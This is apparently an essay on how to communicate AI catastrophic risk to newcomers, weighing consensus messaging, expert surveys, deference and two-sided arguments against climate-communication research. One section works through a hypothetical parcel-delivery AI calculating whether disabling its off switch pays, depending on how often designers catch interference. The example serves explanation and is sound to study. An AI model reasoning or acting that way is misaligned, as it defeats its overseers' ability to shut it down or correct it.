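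| Outcome | *Scientific-Consensus Communication* | *A 27-country test* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in the scientific claim | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | – | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | – | No direct effect |

An effect of 0.12 is small. If you picked at random one person who had read the message and one who hadn't, the one who had read it would have the stronger belief about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing. The message has a larger effect on how much people think scientists agree, for which the figure is about 65%.

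The 27-country study also tested adding that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis, but this made no further difference. Perhaps there was little to correct, since participants had underestimated the 88% figure by only 4 points on average, compared with 12 for the 97% figure. The 97% message worked better on people who hadn't heard it before and on people with less trust in climate scientists, which is encouraging for anyone addressing newcomers. But the study used convenience samples, and 68% of participants had a degree.

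### Skilled or biased?

A listener who hears that nearly all scientists agree may think they are good at finding the truth, or that they have some other reason to say the same thing. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked Americans what they would believe about climate change if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. Among the 847 people who got no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement, or about 12 points over the whole range. As agreement rose, people rated the scientists as more skilled but more biased.

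About a quarter of them believed less as agreement rose. Some of that may be noise, because people answered similar questions five times. Orchinik and colleagues also gave another group a reason to think the scientists know their subject, in a paragraph on the long history of climate science, and belief rose by a further 2.4 points.

Some people also resist a message because it feels like pressure, a response psychologists call reactance. Landrum and Slater describe an experiment in which strong supporters of free markets trusted climate scientists less after reading a consensus message. But *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no evidence that the messages backfire.

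### What do AI researchers think?

People who quote experts on AI risk often use a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2023. The survey is now old, and it asked about extinction in several ways. Kestin and Soares report the results for the question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", where the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

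The 97% climate figure is a share of scientists, whereas the 5% is the median probability that researchers gave. A newcomer could easily hear it as "5% of experts are worried", although at least half of those who answered gave 5% or more.

The gap between the median and the mean also shows how divided they were. Half gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%. An advocate can accurately quote the mean and a sceptic the median, but neither figure represents a consensus.

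The newest survey is a Delphi study, reported in Noetel's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which experts answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing what the others said. The 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. They named finance among the most vulnerable sectors, so "catastrophic" covered more than extinction, and the result doesn't update the 2023 figure. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes the participants as AI risk experts from industry, academia, government and the community, and people who think the risks are negligible are unlikely to become AI risk experts.

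### The 2023 statement and the dissenters

The best-known expert warning about AI is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but doesn't put a number on that risk. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

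The signatures are a good answer to anyone who thinks that only cranks worry about this. They are much weaker evidence of what experts in general believe, because a list of signatories doesn't show how many people declined to sign. The statement also gives no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both sign in good faith. It is also a statement that most of the public would accept. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same sentence.

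The dissenters are just as eminent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued against Bengio at the Munk Debate, with Melanie Mitchell on his side. A newcomer who hears Hinton's warning may soon hear LeCun dismiss it.

Climate communicators have the same difficulty. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes studies in which people perceived less agreement among climate scientists after reading news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space. Such reports are misleading because nearly all climate scientists agree, but a report that presents both Hinton's and LeCun's views on AI risk is accurate, since AI experts do disagree.

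### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Telling people that experts agree works only if the experts do agree and the public underestimates how much. AI researchers agree on much less than climate scientists do, and the public may not be underestimating anything. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which US voters rated society-wide AI risks as both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. That may also be why the expert-opinion argument did worst in the AI Impacts polls, where most people's initial estimates were already above the 5% given in the argument.

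A sceptical newcomer who puts the risk at one in a million and assumes that scientists do too would learn something from the 2023 survey. It is unclear how many newcomers assume this, because none of the surveys measured what they think experts believe.

Citing a low level of expert agreement may be worse than not mentioning agreement at all. Landrum and Slater describe an experiment by Chinn and colleagues on scientific issues that were not very politically or religiously charged. People who read that 25% or 45% of scientists agreed with a claim thought it less certain than did people who read nothing about agreement. Figures of 65% or more made no significant difference. If the same is true of AI risk, telling newcomers that "a third of researchers think this could happen" might lower their estimate of the risk, even when it is meant as a warning.

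A speaker can still honestly correct the idea that the worry is fringe. For example, they could say that half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, and that other leading researchers think the danger is exaggerated.

### How can a layperson choose between experts?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who lacks the knowledge to judge a question can still choose sensibly between two experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

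A consensus message is meant for people who don't have time for the arguments, so they need another way to decide which experts to trust. Credentials don't help much, since Hinton, who is worried about AI risk, and LeCun, who is not, shared the same Turing Award. The remaining criteria are the experts' track records, how much they agree with each other, and whether they have a stake in the answer.

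Goldman was most hopeful about judging experts by their track records. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. But nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe. The nearest substitute is forecasts of AI progress. Both the experts and the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament underestimated that progress, the experts by slightly less. That is a reason to give experts a little more weight on how soon AI will become very capable, but it is little evidence of whether people will keep control of it.

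*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar point. There is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk, so experts often give their best guess. Lohn accepts that such guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use methods that don't require a probability.

Agreement is worth less than it seems if the experts haven't reached their views independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so that counting the followers adds nothing. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn about a risk if it is real as if it is not. Ten experts who each made up their own mind and all gave a warning would have a combined likelihood ratio of:

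2¹⁰ = 1,024

If ten experts agreed but nine were just following the first, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than the first expert's opinion alone. The experts who warn about AI fall somewhere between that case and full independence. Many of them have read the same few writers, but Hinton and Bengio spent decades building neural networks before they warned about them, and they had good reason to resist the conclusion that AI is dangerous.

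Landrum and Slater argue that consensus points towards the truth when a scientific community has the right habits, such as organised scepticism, competition and peer review. AI researchers apply these habits to claims about how well a system performs on a test, but nobody peer-reviews their p(doom) estimates.

### Are AI researchers experts on this question?

People who train AI systems know a lot about what the systems can do and how well anyone can set the systems' goals. But whether a system could escape correction and do enormous harm also depends on companies, governments, computer security and weapons, and most AI researchers have no special knowledge of those.

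Many AI experts haven't studied the safety arguments closely. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Only 15% said they were very familiar with AI safety, even though the term was defined broadly. Field later found that many of the experts in his study were unfamiliar with specific safety concepts such as instrumental convergence. In the 2019 survey, 68% thought AI safety should have a higher priority, but someone could want more safety research while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

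Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many of them entered the field because they were already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than you would expect from their numbers. Similarly, you would expect people who investigate UFOs for a living to think UFOs are worth investigating. Volcanologists also chose a subject they thought important, but their agreement is stronger evidence because eruptions regularly test their forecasts.

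So a newcomer must choose between researchers who mostly haven't studied the question and specialists who mostly started out concerned. One sensible response is to treat both groups as well-informed witnesses. If the people who build these systems admit they can't reliably predict what the systems will do, they are describing their own work, and that admission deserves more weight than their percentage estimates of the risk.

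### Are warnings from AI companies hype?

Goldman's test of interests is the one newcomers are most likely to apply on their own. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could end humanity, they may naturally ask what the company gains. A product that could end the world sounds very powerful, which may impress investors. A large company could meet strict rules more easily than a small rival could. Talk of future catastrophe may also distract people from what the company's products are doing now.

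The same warning can also count as a statement against interest. Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, because few people admit to a debt they don't owe. A company that calls its own technology dangerous invites regulation and lawsuits, and may frighten off customers. Airlines don't advertise that their planes might crash, and few other industries promote their products by calling them dangerous.

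How much money a warning costs the company helps to decide between these readings. Suppose a company would give a vague public warning with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so the warning is almost no evidence. Now suppose the company would delay a profitable product on safety grounds with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so the delay is much stronger evidence. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why a warning deserves more attention when the company loses money by acting on it.

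When an employee resigns and gives up valuable shares to speak about the risks, it is hard to dismiss the warning as marketing. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, although at 75 he had less of a career to lose than most.

A sceptic can reply that the companies are still building the technology. Company heads usually answer that if they stopped, somebody less careful would take the lead. They may well believe this, but a company that only wanted profits would say the same, so their answer is weak evidence of sincerity.

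The dissenters have interests too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he took part in the Munk Debate, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Safety researchers often depend on donors who are already concerned about AI. A newcomer who ignored every expert with something to gain would have few left to listen to, so it makes more sense to trust such experts somewhat less and to look for people who say things they have an incentive to deny.

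### How did the public receive the 2026 warnings?

Polls from autumn 2026 show that the warnings reached people, but not whether people believed them. Most US adults in the Reuters/Ipsos survey had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, and three in four said AI firms were not doing enough. A similar share in a Quinnipiac poll said they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival.

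These results could come from people who believed the warnings and were angry with the companies for carrying on, or equally from people who had distrusted the companies for years and ignored what their executives said. To tell these apart, a pollster would have to ask whether people thought the warnings were sincere, with separate questions about company heads and staff. No published poll seems to do this.

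Surveys of trust usually don't measure whether people trust a source to describe AI's dangers honestly. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults that measured trust in the government and AI companies to control AI. Someone who thinks a company can't control AI may find its warning more believable as a result.

Landrum and Slater cite a 2019 Pew survey in which most Americans trusted scientists in general, although Republicans and Democrats differed widely on environmental researchers. AI researchers may not benefit much from that general trust, since many of them work for AI companies. When Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2019 whom they trusted to shape advanced AI in the public interest, the researchers rated independent scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations highest. They gave most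 Western technology companies only moderate ratings and Facebook a low one. Americans in an earlier survey had rated the US military among the most trustworthy, so a messenger whom researchers trust may be the wrong one for the public.

### Has anyone tested the messenger?

A proper test would give everyone the same warning about AI and vary only who delivers it, or keep the same messenger and vary only what they say experts think. There seems to be no published experiment of either kind on catastrophic AI risk.

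The closest work on consensus messages concerns the benefits of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages indirectly increased support for AI research. People who saw the messages perceived more consensus, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. The gateway model may therefore apply to AI, but critics of the climate studies dispute this kind of indirect effect. A message that gives people hope may also work differently from one that frightens them.

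Some studies of AI risk used different messengers but also changed other things. The media items in Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning, and articles from Salon and Vox. If one item persuaded people more than another, the speaker, the format or the argument could be the reason. Engagious likewise changed both the messenger and the content when it replaced tech leaders' warnings with a real incident.

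In a better experiment, researchers could write one paragraph about the risk and randomly attribute it to a company's chief executive, a former employee, a university professor or nobody. The design would be simple, but it would need many participants. If the effect on belief were about 0.12 standard deviations, as in the consensus experiments, researchers would need around 1,100 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. The AI Impacts polls had about 570 people in total.

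## Why might a newcomer prefer the reasoning to the experts' verdict?

Some newcomers may not want a verdict about AI risk, even from a trustworthy source, and would rather hear the reasons. Deference means adopting a belief because a trusted person or group holds it, without checking the reasons. A first-principles explanation builds a conclusion step by step from premises the listener can check.

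Sceptical newcomers may well prefer the reasoning to the experts' verdict, but this hypothesis has had very little direct testing. The closest experiments are about climate change, and the closest study of AI risk used machine-learning researchers as participants.

### Why the reasons might appeal

The simplest reason is that AI experts disagree. Unlike a patient whose doctors all give the same diagnosis, a newcomer who wants to defer on AI risk first has to choose between Hinton and LeCun, and Goldman's tests for choosing between experts don't settle which of them to trust.

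People who argue about the evidence for climate change without knowing how warming works often end up quoting rival authorities or questioning each other's motives, according to Ranney and Clark (2016) in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*. Somebody who knows the mechanism can ask an opponent which part of it is wrong.

A listener can also check a mechanism by asking whether each step really leads to the next. When a researcher just puts the risk at 5%, the listener can only judge whether to trust the researcher. They will still take some of the mechanism on trust, since almost nobody who reads about the greenhouse effect has measured how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light. But they are trusting a small fact that few people dispute rather than a large, widely disputed conclusion.

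Laying out the argument in steps also lets a listener say where they disagree. A software engineer who can recite the whole argument but rejects step 4 has shown the speaker what to discuss next, and he may have found a real weakness. Someone who has heard only that experts are worried can accept that or dismiss it, and the speaker learns little from either reaction.

Finally, being told to defer can feel like pressure. "Cleverer people than you believe this" is irritating to hear, even when it is true. This reason has the least support of the four. *Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (Rotman, Weber and Perkins, 2020) suggests that appeals to scientific consensus may be counterproductive, but Rode and colleagues found no evidence that they backfire. No experiment seems to have tested whether newcomers to AI risk feel pressured, or whether they believe less as a result.

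### The case for deferring anyway

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that it is usually bad advice to tell students, as most teachers do, to weigh the arguments on controversial public questions and make up their own minds. You wouldn't tell a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself, and Huemer doubts that gun control or evolution is any different.

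He compares three policies for an ordinary person who wants to believe truths and avoid believing falsehoods. The person can adopt the view most experts hold, suspend judgement, or assess the arguments personally and give the experts' opinions no weight. If the experts agree, someone who follows the third policy either reaches their conclusion and gains nothing, reaches a different one and is probably wrong, or reaches none and has probably missed a truth.

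Huemer illustrates this with two measuring instruments, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If you can use only one, you should use the better one. But a listener can both ask the experts and think. Suppose the experts are the 80% instrument on a yes-or-no question, the listener is the 60% one, and their mistakes are independent:

both right: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

both wrong: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

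only the experts right: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

only the listener right: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

When the listener and the experts agree, they are right about 86% of the time (0.48 out of 0.56). When they disagree, the experts are right about 73% of the time (0.32 out of 0.44). So the listener should side with the experts either way, as Huemer says, but can be more confident when their own reasoning leads to the same answer.

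Huemer rejects this compromise because the gain is tiny and people are tempted to give their own impressions too much weight. That is a fair worry, and the gain is even smaller if listeners get their ideas from the same experts. But when a catastrophe is possible, people have to act on a probability, so a better idea of how confident to be has some value.

When experts disagree, Huemer instead advises laypeople to suspend judgement, because they are unlikely to settle a question that intelligent people have studied for years without settling. AI risk is such a question, so his argument gives a newcomer no reason to adopt Hinton's warning. It doesn't support dismissing the warning as nonsense either, since that is also a definite answer to an unsettled question. Suspended judgement is hard to express as a percentage, but putting the risk at one in a million seems too confident to be compatible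 with it.

Huemer gives the example of an undergraduate who tells you that he has studied a question in moral philosophy thoroughly and reached a conclusion. You wouldn't adopt his conclusion just because he told you this. But if his method isn't reliable enough to convince you, it is hard to see why it should convince him. The example is uncomfortable for anyone who has just read a persuasive essay. A newcomer who wouldn't change their mind just because a neighbour had spent a weekend reading about AI should ask why their own weekend of reading deserves more trust.

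Huemer does allow exceptions. People may do better by thinking for themselves if many experts are biased or haven't made a serious effort, and if ordinary people would be less prone to the same failing. The first condition seems to hold for AI, since many experts work for AI companies and most haven't studied the safety arguments closely. The second is harder to meet, because newcomers have studied those arguments even less and may have biases of their own.

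Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written for the effective altruism movement, defends a broader policy called epistemic modesty. He argues that you should give your own judgement no more weight than that of anyone equally well placed to judge, which in practice means following the balance of expert opinion. He suggests keeping two estimates, one of how the question looks to you and another of what you believe after taking other people's views into account. A newcomer might say "the risk looks like 0.1% to me, but plenty of researchers say 5% or more, so I'd plan on 1%".

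Critics of Huemer reply that sensible deference already takes a good deal of thought, because a person has to work out who the experts are, whether they agree, and whether they are talking about their own subject. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, ties the value of thinking for oneself to forming a "critical identity" as well as to getting the right answer. That may be a good reason for citizens to work through public questions, but it doesn't show that doing so will make their beliefs more accurate.

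### Feeling that you understand

People tend to think they understand how everyday things such as zips and toilets work until somebody asks them to explain. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ranney and Clark invite their readers to spend 40 seconds explaining how global warming works. They report that some environmental scientists and climate communication specialists couldn't do it and were distressed to find out.

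A smooth five-step explanation of AI can leave a newcomer feeling well informed without much understanding, which counts in favour of deferring to the experts. Asking the newcomer to explain the steps back is a better test than asking whether they made sense.

However, it may not make the listener more open-minded. Ranney and Clark cite an experiment by Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman (2013) in which people who had to explain how something would work became less sure that they understood it and more moderate in their views. When Crawford and Ruscio later repeated the experiment with political policies, people again reported less understanding, but their views did not change.

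The best experimental evidence for Huemer's side comes from a paper that argues for giving people more information. Ranney and Clark showed 104 students at the University of California, Berkeley, true but misleading climate statistics. One such statistic is that the Earth cooled slightly between 1940 and 1975, which leaves out the much longer warming trend. On a scale from 1 to 9, acceptance of global warming fell from 6.5 to 6.2 among students who saw two of these statistics. It was 5.9 among students who saw eight, though nobody had measured their views beforehand.

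These were students at a prestigious university, and a handful of selected facts moved them away from the truth. A student who had deferred to climate scientists would not have been misled. Newcomers to AI risk are in a similar position, because they can check whether each step of an argument follows but usually can't tell what a speaker has left out.

### Does explaining a mechanism persuade people?

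People can accept a scientific conclusion without knowing the reasons for it. Ranney and Clark surveyed 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego, and 80% accepted that global warming was happening. Only 12% could say even roughly that gases in the atmosphere trap heat. Nobody correctly explained the essential point, that energy arrives mostly as visible light and leaves as infrared. Those who knew more accepted global warming slightly more (a correlation of 0.22), but most of the acceptance must have come from something else, probably deference to experts.

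Ranney and Clark then tested whether an explanation would raise acceptance further. They wrote a 400-word text that takes about two minutes to read. It explains that sunlight warms the Earth, that the Earth gives off the energy as infrared light, and that greenhouse gases absorb this light, so the energy takes longer to escape. When people add more of these gases, the energy escapes even more slowly and the planet warms.

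The table gives the rise in acceptance as a share of the room left on the scale.

| Participants | Explanation | Rise at first test | Rise at later test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 126 undergraduates | 400-word text | 14% | – |
| 80 undergraduates | The same text, online | 12% | 9% after about 4 days |
| 38 online workers | The same text, online | 11% | 11% after about 5 days |
| 63 school pupils | 45 minutes of lessons in one week | 15% after 3 days | 6% after 34 days |

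These percentages make the effect look larger than it was. In the second row, average acceptance rose from 6.20 to 6.54 on a scale from 1 to 9:

(6.54 − 6.20) / (9 − 6.20) ≈ 12%

That is a third of a point. The same students' scores on how warming works rose from 3.8 to 6.5 out of 9, so the text taught them a lot but changed their opinion only a little. The opinion change mostly lasted for several days, while the studies of AI arguments provide no evidence that their effects lasted that long.

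Ranney and Clark also looked for signs that the explanation drove liberals and conservatives further apart, and found none. Among the online workers, five of the eight most conservative people moved towards acceptance and only one moved away. With 38 people, though, Ranney and Clark could have missed quite a strong pattern.

A bigger weakness is that every participant received the explanation, so some of the rise could come from answering twice or from demand effects. In two experiments, Ranney and Clark tried to check for this by having some students answer only after reading. They say the check was successful but leave its results out of the article. The check couldn't have detected whether people agreed with the text out of politeness.

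### Tests with a control group

In *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts*, Taube, Ranney and colleagues added the control group that the original experiments lacked. The team included the researcher behind those experiments. They randomly assigned 178 people, nearly all native German speakers, to read the 400-word explanation, a simpler version that used the image of a greenhouse, or a text about research on communication.

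| Text | Knowledge of the mechanism (0–9) | Acceptance of human-caused climate change (1–9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original explanation | 4.57 | 7.00 |
| Greenhouse image | 3.38 | 7.05 |
| Unrelated text | 2.17 | 6.97 |

Both explanations taught people something, but acceptance was almost the same in all three groups. The study isn't precise enough to rule out an effect. The 0.03-point gap between the first and last rows has a margin of error of about a third of a point, and a rise as large as the one Ranney and Clark found would be only just within that range.

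In a second experiment by Taube and colleagues, 219 people watched either a four-minute video on the mechanism of climate change, a video on its consequences, or no video. Acceptance rose by 0.20 points after the mechanism video, 0.21 after the consequences video, and 0.03 with no video. These differences between groups could have been due to chance. The people who saw the consequences video learned little about the mechanism, so their acceptance didn't rise because they understood how warming works. Taube and colleagues suggest that both video groups may have been agreeing with what they thought the researchers believed.

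Rotman and colleagues claim clearer support for explaining mechanisms than their first experiment provides. Among 140 online workers, average belief in human-caused warming was 5.91 out of 7 after a text on the mechanism, 5.79 after one on the consequences and 6.00 after no text. Their claim rests on an indirect effect. People who read about the mechanism were more likely to say the study had changed their understanding, and people who said so believed more strongly in human-caused warming. But someone who already believes in global warming may give a text about it more credit, so the link between reported understanding and belief doesn't show that understanding caused the belief.

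The most encouraging result comes from a separate laboratory. According to Taube and colleagues, Joslyn and Demnitz (2020) found that a version of Ranney and Clark's explanation increased the amount people would contribute to a climate cause, with the largest effect among conservatives. That is close to what an advocate would hope for with sceptics, and it concerns money as well as opinions.

Explaining a mechanism may not be more persuasive than giving other information, though. Ranney and Velautham (2021), in *Climate change cognition and education*, list ten kinds of brief information that raised acceptance of climate change in their own laboratory's experiments. The list includes explanations of the mechanism, but also surprising statistics and a comparison between graphs of temperature and of the stock market. They don't describe any of the ten as a "silver bullet".

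### Would this work for AI risk?

Climate change is easier to explain than AI risk because the mechanism is settled physics. Ranney and Clark expected their text to hold up well against counterarguments because people who deny global warming have no reasonable rival mechanism. AI sceptics have rival accounts, for instance that AI will remain a tool without goals, or that developers will retrain whatever misbehaves. An honest explanation of AI risk has to include premises that well-informed people reject, so it will probably change listeners' views less than the climate text did.

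The climate experiments also measured how explanations affect people's beliefs, not whether people want them. Taube and colleagues came closer to testing whether people want explanations in their last study, where 269 Americans could choose a video on how warming works, from one to five minutes long, or watch nothing. People who already cared more about the environment were more inclined to seek out information. If AI is similar, the people least concerned about it may be the least willing to sit through an explanation, which would count against the hypothesis.

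The AI Impacts polls and Wilson's survey don't settle whether newcomers prefer the reasoning to the experts' verdict, because their rankings of expert opinion against other arguments were too imprecise and neither let people choose what to read.

Researchers could test this preference directly and cheaply by offering people who start out unconcerned two links, one to what experts think and one to how AI could cause harm, and recording which they open. They would also need to assign the same two texts at random to other unconcerned people, since the text people pick may not be the one that changes their minds.

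### What machine-learning researchers liked reading

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 machine-learning researchers rate eight introductions to AI safety. They chose the researchers at random from people with papers at three leading conferences in 2021. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* combines ratings of how much the researchers liked each item, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table lists the items from most to least preferred.

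| Item | Subject | Place in the reading order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* | Styles of thinking about future AI | 2nd |
| Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | What AI researchers think of the arguments | 6th |
| Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Why language researchers should care about safety | 1st |
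| Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Common misconceptions | 7th |
| Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | A short overview | 1st |
| Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | Research directions | 5th |
| Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | How a trained system could end up with the wrong goals | 4th |
| Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | A detailed argument that advanced AI is a serious risk | 3rd |

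Small differences in ranking mean little. Participants' ratings of how much they liked each item averaged 5.7 out of 7 for Steinhardt's series and 5.4 for Gates's talk, and a reader who compared the two figures found that chance could easily explain the gap. Everyone went through the items in the same order, so an early item may have affected opinions of later ones. Participants could also see the authors' names and probably knew that one item was by the person running the survey.

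The written comments are more useful than the ranking. Researchers wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fears or existential risk.

These comments help separate two meanings of "first principles". One is abstract philosophy that starts from claims about rational agents in general. The other is a technical account of how a real system works and what could go wrong in it, backed by evidence where there is some. Carlsmith's talk goes carefully from premise to premise, but it came last, so being able to follow the steps was evidently not enough for these readers. They wanted the steps to be about machines they recognised.

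They also wanted authors from their own field, which is partly a wish to defer. A reader can want reasons and still care a good deal about who gives them. But an author's standing can't explain the whole ranking, because Russell, who wrote a leading textbook on AI, came fifth, and Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, came second, though Gates was reporting what AI researchers had said.

The main flaw is that Gates and Burns asked how much the researchers liked each item, but didn't ask whether any had changed their minds. Readers can like a text because it says nothing they would dispute. One commenter noticed that the two least popular items, by Cotra and Carlsmith, may also be the most direct about existential risk. Perhaps the researchers disliked the conclusion and blamed the presentation, or perhaps they disliked Carlsmith's talk but still came away more worried.

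Newcomers may want something different again. They have no research field of their own to hear from, and a technical account that suits a conference author could be hard for a nurse to follow. The researchers' wish for evidence and realistic examples seems most likely to apply to newcomers too, but that is a guess.

### One claim as a verdict and as steps

Suppose a sceptic hears only the experts' verdict: "Some of the world's leading AI researchers warn that a capable AI system might resist being switched off." The sceptic can believe these researchers, or say that they are wrong or have something to sell, but either way the conversation is then about the researchers.

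To break the same claim into steps, suppose a company asks a system to deliver as many parcels as possible over the next year.

| Step | What a listener can check | Where a sceptic can object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Someone gives the system a long task | Whether companies want this | They could stick to short tasks |
| 2. The system compares plans by how well each one does the task | Whether today's systems foresee obstacles and work around them | It may repeat familiar patterns and never plan this far ahead |
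| 3. If it is off, it delivers no parcels | Nothing beyond common sense | A replacement could take over, or the task could include stopping on request |
| 4. So plans that keep it running do better | Simple arithmetic | A penalty for interfering could outweigh the gain |
| 5. It has some way to stay on | What the company lets it control | People can withhold that control |

A listener can do the arithmetic in step 4 with invented numbers. Suppose the system would deliver 100,000 parcels if it kept running, and there is a 20% chance that someone switches it off at the start. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver:

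0.8 × 100,000 = 80,000

If disabling the switch takes enough time to cost it 5,000 parcels, it can expect 95,000, so interfering looks better.

In the sceptic's objection, the designers deduct 50,000 from the score whenever they catch the system interfering. If they catch it half the time, interfering is worth 95,000 − 25,000 = 70,000, which is less than the 80,000 for not interfering, so the sceptic is right. If they catch it one time in ten, interfering is worth 95,000 − 5,000 = 90,000, and the sceptic is wrong. The two plans are worth the same when the designers catch 30% of attempts.

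A sceptic who began with "they'd just train it not to" now knows that their case depends on how often people would notice, which researchers can investigate. A sceptic who objects at step 2 would want evidence about how far ahead these systems plan, while one who objects at step 5 would want to know what the company had connected the system to.

Someone who accepts all five steps has learned that resistance is possible and roughly what it depends on, but may still have no idea whether it is 1% or 50% likely. They might reasonably go back to people who work with such systems for their estimates, and they can now ask better questions.

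## Does admitting that an objection is strong build trust?

In the parcel example, the sceptic said that designers would train the system to leave its off switch alone. That works if they catch more than 30% of its attempts to interfere and fails if they catch fewer. Many objections to catastrophic AI risk are like this, correct under some conditions and wrong under others. A speaker who knows about such an objection can do four things with it:

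- Ignore it, and present only the case for the risk.
- Mention it, perhaps with "some people think designers could train this away", and move on.
- Answer it, by explaining why a penalty fails when designers rarely catch the system.
- Concede that it has force and say what remains. Penalties do work when designers catch most attempts, but nobody knows how many they would catch with a very capable system.

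Researchers call a message that ignores objections one-sided and a message that presents them two-sided. A two-sided message is refutational if it answers the objections and non-refutational if it only mentions them. A concession fits neither of these last two labels well, because it accepts part of the objection and answers the rest. Psychologists have studied the other three kinds of message for 80 years but have rarely tested concessions separately, and almost none of their work concerns AI.

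### The soldiers and the radio programme

In early 1945, the US Army feared that its soldiers would expect Japan to collapse soon after Germany. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues played soldiers one of two radio programmes, both arguing that the war with Japan would last at least two more years. One gave only reasons to expect a long war, while the other also described America's advantages and Japan's weaknesses.

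The results depended on what the men already believed. Among those who had expected a short war, the share who raised their estimates minus the share who lowered them was 48% after the two-sided programme and 36% after the one-sided one. Among those who already expected a long war, the one-sided programme did better, by 52% to 23%.

The two-sided programme was better at changing the minds of men who expected a short war, but Japan surrendered in August 1945, so those men had been right. Sceptical newcomers resemble them, so raising objections may help a speaker persuade newcomers even when their doubts are correct.

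The two-sided programme also failed to mention that the Soviet Union might join in, which was a good reason to expect a short war. Soldiers noticed this omission more than they did in the one-sided programme, presumably because people who are told they will hear both sides check whether they have. A speaker who answers five easy objections to AI risk and skips the hard one could have the same problem.

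### Answered and unanswered objections

Two meta-analyses, by Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999, pooled the many later experiments. Both found that refutational messages are slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, and non-refutational messages slightly less. *Testing a model of message sidedness* compared all three kinds directly and found the same order consistently across 17 messages.

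The table gives O'Keefe's averages as correlations. Correlations are hard to picture, so the last column converts them to points on a scale like IQ's, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A correlation of 0.10 is worth 3 points on this scale, which comes from O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*.

| Compared with a one-sided message | Correlation with persuasion | Points on an IQ-like scale |
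| --- | --- | --- |
| Refutational two-sided | about 0.08 | +2.4 |
| Non-refutational two-sided | about −0.05 | −1.5 |
| All 107 two-sided comparisons together | −0.002 | 0 |

The last row could mislead somebody into thinking that objections make no difference, because it averages two opposite effects that cancel out. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that averaging very different studies can produce a meaningless mean, as it does here. The first two rows are more useful, although they still mix politics and health with advertisements.

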